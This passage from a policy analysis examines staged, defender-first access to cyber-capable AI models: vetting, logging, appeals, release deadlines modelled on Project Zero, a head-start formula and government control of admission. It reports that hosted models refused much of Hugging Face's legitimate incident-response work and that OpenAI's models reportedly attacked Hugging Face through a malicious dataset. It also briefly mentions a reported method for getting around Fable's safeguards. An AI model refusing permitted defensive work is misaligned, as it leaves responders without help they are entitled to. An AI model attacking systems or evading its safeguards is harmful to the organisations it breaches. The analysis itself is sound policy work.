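| Malicious applicants refused | 18 | 19 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 2 | 1 |

Under the moderate check, 499 of the 517 people refused, or about 97%, are honest. Switching to the strict check keeps out one more malicious applicant but turns away another 998 honest ones. This could be worthwhile if the model would let that one person shut down a power grid, but not if the person could do the same damage with an open model.

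Second attempts complicate the choice of check. If everyone the moderate check refused could try once more with the same odds of passing, about 474 of the 499 honest applicants would get in, but so would about two of the 18 malicious ones, roughly double the number without second attempts. In practice the odds would differ, since someone with an expired passport would fail again. A developer should therefore require new evidence for a second attempt. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so when their circumstances have changed or they have stronger proof.

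### Logs and confidentiality

Even the strict check lets in some malicious users, so the developer also has to monitor what people do once they have access. A single request to explain a published security flaw looks ordinary, so the developer needs to keep earlier requests to spot suspicious patterns, such as repeated questions about the networks of hospitals that the user's firm has no contract with.

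This conflicts with zero data retention, where the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it warned that access to its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention. Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible.

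In June, Anthropic went further and began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, starting with Fable 5, even for customers who had never asked for cyber functions. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it might hurt the business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

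The security firm has good reason to object, because a month of prompts about its hospitals' unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies in regulated industries said that using another data vendor meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. Some also have strict rules about who may read legal or medical material.

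Both companies have since designed systems that search for patterns without showing staff the customers' content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's under an encryption key that only the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the content to contest a decision. OpenAI now generally requires this system for API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

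Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. It sends alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and needs no human review by Anthropic. This works well against a thief using the security firm's stolen password, because the firm wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the firm itself is malicious, because the firm then reviews the alerts about its own activity. OpenAI's version does alert the developer, but a category and a severity rating give the developer little basis for cutting off a firm that protects 40 hospitals.

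Anthropic was still preparing its system in late 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the real-time filters still apply to these customers.

### Suspension and appeal

An alert is weak evidence that a particular user is malicious. Suppose monitoring in the invented example flagged both malicious users who passed the moderate check and 1% of the honest ones. Suspending all 97 flagged accounts would stop two attackers but also interrupt 95 honest defenders, some perhaps during an emergency. Human review reduces these mistakes but requires someone to read the users' content.

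Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI removes individuals from Daybreak if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a suitable hardware key, a physical device used to log in. To regain access, they must correct the problem, verify their identity again and wait for a new review, with no guarantee of approval.

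Appeals are weaker still. In July 2026 a refused applicant posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff in a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. According to the reply, the programme allowed no retries or appeals, and staff could not overturn or explain the result. OpenAI now offers some people another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision or describe the checks behind it. The company has admitted a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and invited their owners to reapply under the current rules.

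Developers have a reason for secrecy, because a malicious applicant could learn from a detailed explanation what to change. Developers could still tell applicants whether the problem was a document, their professional role or their conduct, and have a second person review the case. Neither company's published rules offer an appeal to anyone outside the company. If the developer suspects only one employee, it could suspend that employee's account and let the rest of the firm keep its access.

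### The reported unauthorised use of Mythos

The best-known failure to keep unauthorised users out happened at the start of Anthropic's most selective programme, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the release. They had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' account of the Bloomberg report (*Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor.

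Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that the company had found no indication of the activity spreading further. The press accounts all rely on Bloomberg's reporting, which drew on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and a person familiar with the matter.

If the report is right, stricter checks on applicants would have made no difference, because these people never applied. Developers need to apply the same logins, user limits and logs to their contractors as to the organisations they admit. The reported use also lasted two weeks, which is a long time if the users have bad intentions. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, cites such reports in arguing that the spread of these capabilities may be inevitable. One incident can't establish that, but it does show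 that more people can reach a model than a short list of approved partners suggests.

### The responders whom hosted models refused

In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse an attack on the company by OpenAI's models. The attacking models had entered through a malicious dataset and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The staff wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

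Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) criticized the providers' safeguards for failing to distinguish responders from attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused much of the work. Hugging Face's team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. Neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the team's systems.

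Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It could recover from the refusal more easily than most organizations because it had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice. A hospital without those resources could be left with no model to use.

Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response and malware analysis, so an approved team should get fewer refusals. But a two-day review is too slow for someone who applies after discovering an intruder.

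### Emergency access and a fallback model

Commey's proposed emergency mode would deal with the delay if the developer approved people beforehand. For example, a hospital could register two responders, whose extra functions would stay off until one of them declared an incident. The functions might then work for three days, with full logging and a review afterwards.

The main weakness of emergency access is that an organisation under attack may have lost control of its accounts, so an intruder could declare the emergency. The developer would therefore need to confirm it with a named person through a separate channel, such as a telephone number registered in advance. The developer could also limit emergency access to reading logs and analysing malware, which responders need urgently and which would help an intruder less. Emergency access would still not help organisations that had never registered,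 and it would require victims to send sensitive evidence to an outside company.

Hugging Face recommends that organisations keep a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure. This avoids both the refusals and the loss of confidentiality, but the organisation must pay for the hardware and test the model again whenever it changes. The model will also probably be several months behind the best hosted ones, and no outside provider will notice if an employee misuses it. Few small hospitals could manage this alone. A security firm or national response team could maintain one model for many of them, if it could handle several incidents at once.

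### Resale and cloud platforms

A verified user can undo all these checks by passing the model on to unvetted people. OpenAI therefore bans users from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for customers. It also bars them from using it to provide security services to outside clients, and refers companies with such plans to a separate partner programme. This is a problem for the security firm, whose 40 hospitals benefit from the model only if the firm can use it on their behalf.

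Anthropic handles this with a second approval for each service. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model, review the results and give the hospital a finished report. The hospital never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw answers. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, and it does not yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Surnow proposes much the same for small and foreign companies, with the developer or a trusted third party scanning their systems for them. The arrangement lets organisations that could never pass the checks themselves benefit from the model, but a dishonest or careless firm could harm all its clients.

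Cloud platforms add another company between the developer and the user. OpenAI warned in April that it may have less direct knowledge of who is using a model through another company's platform, where, and for what purpose. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic has had trouble with Bedrock because the service does not yet support human review of automated alerts. For now, Anthropic offers the verification programme there only to organisations with an exemption from its data retention rule.

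Smaller intermediaries face similar problems. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, normally lets customers choose zero data retention. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* warns that the company cannot honour that choice for requests to Claude models with the cyber safeguards turned off, because Anthropic sets the privacy terms. Cursor is not a party to the verification agreement and has no obligations under it. Customers could easily overlook this, since they apply and change the settings inside Cursor's product.

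Before opening an access class through an intermediary, a developer should settle who checks the end user, who keeps the logs and who handles appeals. It also needs to be able to cut off a customer without waiting for the intermediary, which may not want to lose the sale.

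## Setting the dates

After choosing which users to admit first, a developer has to decide how long they will have exclusive access to the capability. It also needs a rule for ending that period, because a length that looked right in January may look wrong by June. The rule affects how hard the first users work and whether everyone else can believe their turn will come.

### Four rules for opening the next stage

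In the controller example, the public is due to get the model on 1 December. If the water and power companies have installed only 70% of the urgent repairs by then, what happens next depends on the rule the developer published.

| Rule | Published wording | Result on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | "Public access opens on 1 December." | Access opens with 30% of the repairs missing. |
| Milestone | "Public access opens when operators have installed 80% of the urgent repairs." | Access stays closed until operators reach 80%, however long that takes. |
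| Fixed date that evidence can postpone | "Public access opens on 1 December, or on 1 March if operators have installed less than 80%." | Access opens on 1 March, whatever happens in between. |
| Open-ended discretion | "Public access opens when we judge it safe." | The developer decides, and outsiders can't predict the decision. |

A fixed date is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether the developer kept it. It also gives the manufacturers a strong reason to finish repairs by November, because attackers may have the same tool in December. The developer is unlikely to delay release forever, since it would have to break its word in public. But if repairs go badly that year, the developer must either release the capability on schedule anyway or lose its credibility.

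A milestone measures whether the window has achieved its purpose. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to concrete results such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship a repair. However, the people responsible for these results may benefit from delay. A security company has a commercial reason to prolong the window if its competitors lack the model. Some milestones are also impossible to reach. If a quarter of the controllers are too old to repair, operators can never meet a milestone of repairing 80% of them, and a temporary restriction becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

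A release date that the developer can postpone if evidence warrants it keeps most of the pressure of a fixed date and avoids some of its worst outcomes. Its credibility depends on how much delay is allowed. If the developer can postpone a December release only once, by three months, a water company can still plan to have access by March at the latest. If the developer could postpone as often as it liked, the date would be no firmer than a milestone.

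Discretion lets a developer respond to unforeseen events, such as a failure of its vetting. Anthropic kept this discretion when it began Project Glasswing. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview with no intention of releasing the model to the public. Anthropic widened access within two months, so discretion need not lead to permanent delay. But a software company outside the programme in April had no date to plan around, and the wait was a serious disadvantage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that independent researchers who look for flaws through bug-bounty platforms had no access and could use only considerably less powerful tools.

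Discretion also leaves the decision to a company with money at stake. Commey points out that restricted access protects a developer's subscription revenue, keeps customers dependent on it and gives it their usage data, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. But the wish to win customers may also lead a developer to release a model too early if other people will suffer the harm from misuse. In both cases, outsiders have no published standard for judging the decision.

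### Deadlines for software flaws

Software security offers the best evidence on these rules, because researchers who find flaws have had to choose between the same rules for decades. A researcher usually reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and publishes the details later. In the meantime, the company can write a patch, and attackers don't know about the flaw unless they find it themselves. This delay resembles a defender-first window for an AI model. Commey compares an attacker who obtains a substitute model to one who finds the flaw independently, and a defender who deploys protection to a company that releases its patch.

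*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of deadline. A planner acting for society sets a protected period before disclosure, and the software company then decides when to release its patch. The company typically releases it later than would be best for society. It has a reason to delay if it pays for the repair but not for most of its customers' losses. The planner does best to shorten the protected period so that the company releases the patch sooner, and sometimes the company then releases it on the day of disclosure.

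Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI windows. In the first, Arora and colleagues found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. The second covers users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by disconnecting a controller from the internet. Such workarounds let the planner set a shorter period, but they can also raise the total cost to society, because users who have a workaround impose costs on those who don't.

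Google's experience supports the central result. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, explains that its researchers previously let software companies decide when to disclose flaws. This was in effect a milestone rule, since the researchers waited for a repair before publishing. They followed it for over a decade, and companies took more than six months to repair many flaws and never repaired some.

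Project Zero then adopted a deadline of 90 days. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out how it works:

- If the company ships a patch within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. A patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.
- If the company has no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes then.
- If the company can finish by day 104, it may ask for a grace period, and publication moves to day 120.
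- If attackers are already using the flaw, the 90 days become 7 and the grace period is 3 days.

Under the policy, publication therefore happens when the company reaches the milestone or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, so a company that never reaches the milestone can't prevent publication.

Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Only 60, or about 3%, became public without a patch. Google has extended only 10 of Project Zero's 2,103 deadlines. The longest of those ten waits, from report to publication, was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors.

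These are Google Project Zero's own figures, and there is no comparison group to show how fast companies would have worked without a deadline, so the whole industry may have become quicker anyway. A comparison within one unnamed company, which responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, is more persuasive. Another company began releasing security updates twice as often in response to the policy. The evidence is good enough to conclude that a credible date makes defenders work faster, but not that 90 days is the right length for anything else.

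Keeping to a deadline is also much less risky for Project Zero than it would be for an AI developer. The team argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws hardly helps attackers, because each flaw is usually only one part of a working attack and the rest takes skill. An AI model that writes exploits could supply that skill for every unrepaired flaw at once. An AI developer therefore has a reason to let itself postpone by more than Project Zero's 14 days.

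AI is weakening the 90-day norm. *The Oracle's Gambit* lists three conditions the norm depends on: attackers do not already know the flaw, companies patch it before attackers find it, and attackers need a long time to turn a published patch into an exploit. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and can now take hours, so attackers may be ready long before most users have installed the patch.

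### The chance of a head start

Defenders may still be too slow, even though a deadline can make them hurry. Commey derives a formula for the chance that a selected defender gets a real head start, meaning that it finishes deploying protection before the public release and before a sophisticated adversary obtains a substitute.

The formula has three quantities: the defender's deployment rate, μ, the adversary's substitution rate, λ, and the length of the window, τ. Each rate is the chance per unit of time that the party finishes if it has not finished yet, so the average deployment takes 1/μ and the average substitution takes 1/λ.

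1. At time t, the chance that the defender is still working is e^(−μt).
2. The chance that the adversary still lacks a substitute at that time is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, the chance that both are still waiting is the product, e^(−(μ+λ)t).
3. During the next brief moment, dt, a defender that is still working finishes with probability μ dt. The chance of gaining a head start in that moment is therefore μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt.
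4. Adding up these chances from the start of the window to its end gives the result:

P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release. The fraction in front is the chance that the defender finishes first. A longer window raises only the part in brackets, which cannot exceed one, so the chance of a head start cannot exceed μ/(μ+λ).

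Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 a year for μ and 0.95 a year for λ, so the average deployment takes about five months and the average adversary waits just over a year. The table applies the formula to these values and to two harder cases. The column for a faster adversary uses an average wait of four months, about the shortest lag that British government testers measured for open models. The last column uses values from one of Commey's examples, where deployment takes two years on average and the adversary waits three months.

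| Length of the window | Illustrative values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Faster adversary (μ = 2.5, λ = 3) | Slow defender, fast adversary (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| 30 days | 18% | 17% | 3% |
| Three months | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| Six months | 60% | 43% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 45% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 45% | 11% |

### Why calendar length alone misleads

A 30-day window with the illustrative values gives a better chance of a head start than a one-year window with a slow defender and a fast adversary, so ranking the two by length alone would put them in the wrong order.

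The adversary's speed hardly matters in a very short window, because in 13 days the adversary probably won't obtain a substitute at either of the first two rates, and the defender probably won't finish either. As the window gets long, the chance comes to depend almost entirely on how the two speeds compare. With the illustrative values, it reaches nine-tenths of its maximum after about eight months, or about five with the faster adversary. Delaying wider release beyond that point adds very little head start.

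Speeding up deployment always helps more than lengthening the window by the same proportion. With the illustrative values and a three-month window, doubling the length raises the chance from 42% to 60%, while doubling the deployment rate raises it to 65%. Faster deployment also doesn't make anyone wait longer. A developer considering three extra months might do better to pay for engineers to test the repairs.

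The formula counts a repair as a failure if a sophisticated adversary obtains a substitute even a day before it is finished. But the repair still protects people from casual misusers, who mostly have no substitute until the public release. Setting λ to zero gives the chance of finishing the repair before that release. At the illustrative deployment rate, this chance is 46% with a three-month window and 92% with a one-year window. A long window is therefore easier to justify as protection against casual misuse than as a head start over a state agency.

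The percentages are only as accurate as Commey's illustrative values. The formula also assumes that a defender that is still working is equally likely to finish on any given day, including the first, but real repairs usually take some minimum time. If every deployment took exactly 0.4 years, the average under the illustrative values, a three-month window would give no head start and a six-month window would give one 68% of the time. A developer should ask manufacturers how long their tests and maintenance schedules take, because if the window ends shortly before most of them finish, nearly all of the delay is wasted.

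Commey leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would lower the chance. He also leaves out organisations outside the first class that find their own substitutes and start protecting themselves during the window. Counting those organisations would make a window look more useful.

### Choosing the window and liability together

The formula takes the defender's speed as given. But a defender with six months of early access might use the time for other work, particularly if its customers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) therefore treats the length of the window and liability for harm as a joint decision.

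In the model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A window gives the bank time to remove flaws before the attack can begin. Liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even with a window, because the attacker responds to the bank's incentives. An attacker who expects the bank to repair flaws quickly will hurry to find one first. The bank's additional spending can then exceed the harm it prevents.

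In a hypothetical example, a breach would cost £100 million, and the bank would pay either half or all of that.

| | Bank liable for half | Bank liable for all |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's spending on defence | £4 million | £7 million |
| Chance of a breach | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss from a breach | £10 million | £8 million |
| Total expected cost | £14 million | £15 million |

If the attacker kept its old pace, the higher spending would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. Because the attacker hurries, the chance falls only to 8%, and £3 million of extra spending prevents £2 million of expected loss. The fully liable bank would still spend the money, because it would face a 13% chance of a breach if it kept to the lower spending while the attacker hurried.

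A window weakens this objection to full liability. While the attacker has no access, the bank can respond to strong incentives without setting off a race. Gans therefore finds that liability should be the same or higher when the window is longer. In the main case he analyses, where the bank begins with little exposure to attack, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

A long window also delays access for everyone else, so the best combination may be a short window with partial liability. Depending on the circumstances, choosing the window and liability together can lead to withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. The more valuable wide availability is, the stronger the case for a shorter window and weaker liability. A high enough value would probably favour immediate release, while withholding would probably make sense only where wide availability is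 worth little compared with the harm it would allow.

Gans also considers models that make both the bank and the attacker better at searching. Such improvements make staged access the best choice in more circumstances, but the best window is not necessarily longer. Similarly, under Commey's formula, if deployment and substitution both become twice as fast, a six-week window gives the same chance of a head start as a three-month window did before.

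These results are theoretical, and the ones about policy hold only when the bank's initial exposure is small enough. The bank is also a simpler case because it repairs its own software, while a manufacturer depends on its customers to install each repair. Liability might make the manufacturer ship a patch sooner without making water companies install it. For the controllers, the developer or regulator would need to give both manufacturers and operators a reason to act. For example, manufacturers could have a contractual duty to report finished repairs, and operators could have a legal duty to install them.

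### How long actual windows have been

The word "window" covers very different waits in practice. The table combines five releases that Commey compares with the first widening of Project Glasswing.

| Model | Start and end of the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | From the announcement to publication of the largest version | 264 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | From access for the first partners to the admission of about 150 more organisations | 56 days |
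| Kimi K3 (2026) | From the hosted service to open weights | 11 days |
| Llama 3.1 (2024), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and gpt-oss (2025) | From the announcement to open weights | Same day |

Commey chose his five releases to show a range of approaches, so they can't establish what is typical. Of the five, only Mythos Preview gave defenders a capability that the public lacked. After 56 days, access expanded to another group of vetted users rather than to the public, so the formula for a head start before public release does not apply to that period.

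Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, opened the model's hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Attackers could use the service from the first day, so defenders had no head start. During those eleven days, however, Moonshot could watch how people used the model and withdraw it if something went wrong. That is a reasonable use of a short hosted stage before publishing weights, which cannot be undone, although serious misuse may take longer than eleven days to notice. The stage would have been far too short for repairing software. Even if only selected defenders had been able to use the service, under Commey's illustrative values they would have had about a 7% chance of a head start.

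A model can also be published well before people can use it. For example, a small hospital without a large cluster of processors could make little immediate use of Kimi K3's weights. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are released, and when particular groups can actually use it. A developer could use these records to estimate how much time its defenders had, and base the next window on that estimate.

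### Writing the postponement rule

For most staged releases, a fixed date with a limited postponement is the best of the four rules. It keeps the deadline pressure that worked for Project Zero and gives some protection against releasing an exploit-writing model while water systems are still unrepaired. How well the rule works depends heavily on its wording, though, and the version in the controller example has a flaw.

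That rule grants three more months whenever repairs are late, so a manufacturer that likes having the model before its customers' security consultants do has no reason to finish on time. Project Zero, by contrast, grants a grace period only to companies that commit to finishing within 14 days. The developer could similarly grant the three months only for repairs that manufacturers can show are already in testing.

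When repairs are nowhere near ready, Project Zero would publish anyway, but an AI developer could delay public access and immediately admit more defenders, such as independent researchers and security firms that could design workarounds. Slow manufacturers would lose their exclusive access, while attackers would still have to wait. The developer should also limit this extra delay, since otherwise the most negligent manufacturer could decide when the public gets access.

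Evidence should be able to move a date earlier as well as later. Project Zero cuts its deadline to a week when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy then protects few people. Likewise, if somebody publishes an open model that can write exploits for these controllers, restricting access to the developer's model no longer denies attackers much. The developer should then give the waiting defenders access immediately and decide on public access based on how much casual misuse the restriction still prevents.

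The developer should publish these terms before the first class gets access, along with the name of whoever will measure progress. In July 2025, Google Project Zero announced a trial in which it publicly names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw and gives the date the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). The team hopes this will help companies further down the supply chain prepare to ship the repair. An AI developer could do the same for water companies by announcing which controllers manufacturers are repairing and when the next stage opens, without describing the flaws.

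How firmly a developer holds to a date should depend on what the stage releases. Nobody can recall open weights, so the developer should allow a longer postponement for that stage than for a hosted one, and require someone to confirm that the fixes are in place before it publishes the weights.

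## Choosing who controls admission

Somebody has to apply the admission rules and decide whether to change a release date. Developers mostly did this themselves until June 2026, when the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models and then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model to a short list of customers. These events are the best evidence so far of what happens when a government controls admission, although they involve only two companies and one administration.

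### Four possible authorities

The developer, a government or an independent body can decide who is admitted. A legislature can also write the test into law, so that whoever runs the scheme only has to check whether an applicant meets it. The European Union's 100 gigawatt-hour threshold for choosing an electricity supplier was a rule of this kind.

| | Developer | Government | Independent body | Statutory rule |
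|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and sees how customers use it | Has secret intelligence about attackers, but needs the developer's help to test the model | Knows what developers and governments choose to share | Reflects what legislators knew when they passed it |
| Speed | Days or weeks for an application | Can stop a release within hours; may take much longer to approve one | Slow to set up, then depends on its staff | Quick to apply, slow to change |
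| Accountability | To its owners and customers | To the legislature and courts, if they can see its decisions | To whoever appoints and funds it | Courts can enforce it |
| Legal basis | Ownership of the model, and contracts | Needs a statute to compel anyone | Contracts, or powers that a law gives it | The law itself |
| Whom it may favour | Large customers and business partners | Political allies, domestic firms and its own agencies | Its funders, or the industry its staff came from | Whoever lobbied hardest during drafting |

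A statutory rule leaves the least room for favouritism but goes out of date quickly when technology moves fast. If a law passed in February 2026 had restricted every model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was new that month, by June it would have covered an open-weight model that anyone could download. Legislators can avoid this by fixing the procedure in law and letting someone else update the capability threshold, but they still have to choose who does so.

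Proposals for an independent body are less detailed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of Cowbell, argued that the government is not equipped to oversee frontier models alone. He suggested a public-private body that the AI laboratories would fund and regulators would back with legal authority. Such a body could afford good technical staff, but its budget would depend on the companies it judged. A levy set by law would reduce that problem.

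### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects government communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

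Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It could also work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who would get early access. The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although many accounts described them as a review before public release. The model would therefore go first to the government, then to the partners and then to the public, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last.

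Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that a draft Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and that an early version would have made the review compulsory. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation that officials kept off the list of partners would have no claim under it.

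The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warned that a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would become targets for attackers.

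### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department had defined who could have access by nationality, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

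The government was concerned that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another US company had warned senior officials about this. Researchers had apparently found a method that gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, would not confirm or deny that, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

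Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could spot them too. The company conceded that its safeguards were imperfect but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

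Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and Anthropic was describing a weakness in its own product. Anthropic's description also does not rule out the government's fear, since a trivial demonstration can reveal a serious vulnerability.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations as US ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described as an 18-day standoff. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had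 "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). His post gave other developers very little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June directive applied export law to a hosted service. If a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export, the US government can decide who may use almost any powerful American model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving foreigners access to the model counts as an export under US rules. Those rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. Someone who downloaded Fable's weights would probably be receiving the technology, but a normal user of the hosted model never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself amount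 to its release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that foreigners could use distillation to copy the model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from the version a computer runs. Even though such reconstruction is possible, the export rules do not treat it as an export to give a foreigner in the United States the runnable version.

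The ban was also broader than one of the two provisions that the Commerce Department cited, which concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about those services, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. It also notes that Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have that power.

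A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal challenge may therefore be too slow to help people whom an admission authority wrongly excludes, especially when a new model's advantage lasts only a few months.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The most capable of them was GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access.

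Accounts differ on who chose the customers for OpenAI's staggered rollout. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the US government had individually approved each name. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described customers as needing government clearance, but also reported OpenAI's explanation that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI alone controlled admission if officials only received a list, but it shared that control if officials could remove names.

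OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards broader availability and said it should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news" and said the company had been planning open access. Sol had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own tests. When testers tried it on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found possible starting points for an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore asking for restrictions that OpenAI had not thought necessary.

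*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. That was twelve days after the preview began, which is too short for most software repairs. The delay probably helped officials examine the model more than it helped the partners protect anyone.

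### Did the voluntary process work as a licence?

A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts. The order, the Anthropic directive and the OpenAI preview resembled a licence to different degrees.

| | The order of 2 June | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company need permission? | No | Yes, to serve foreign nationals | Formally no |
| Who influenced the list of early users? | Developer and officials together | The government exempted named organisations | OpenAI proposed names and officials commented |
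| Had the government published its criteria? | No, the capability test is classified | No | No |
| What could an excluded party do? | Nothing under the order | Sue, as one customer did | Wait for the wider release |

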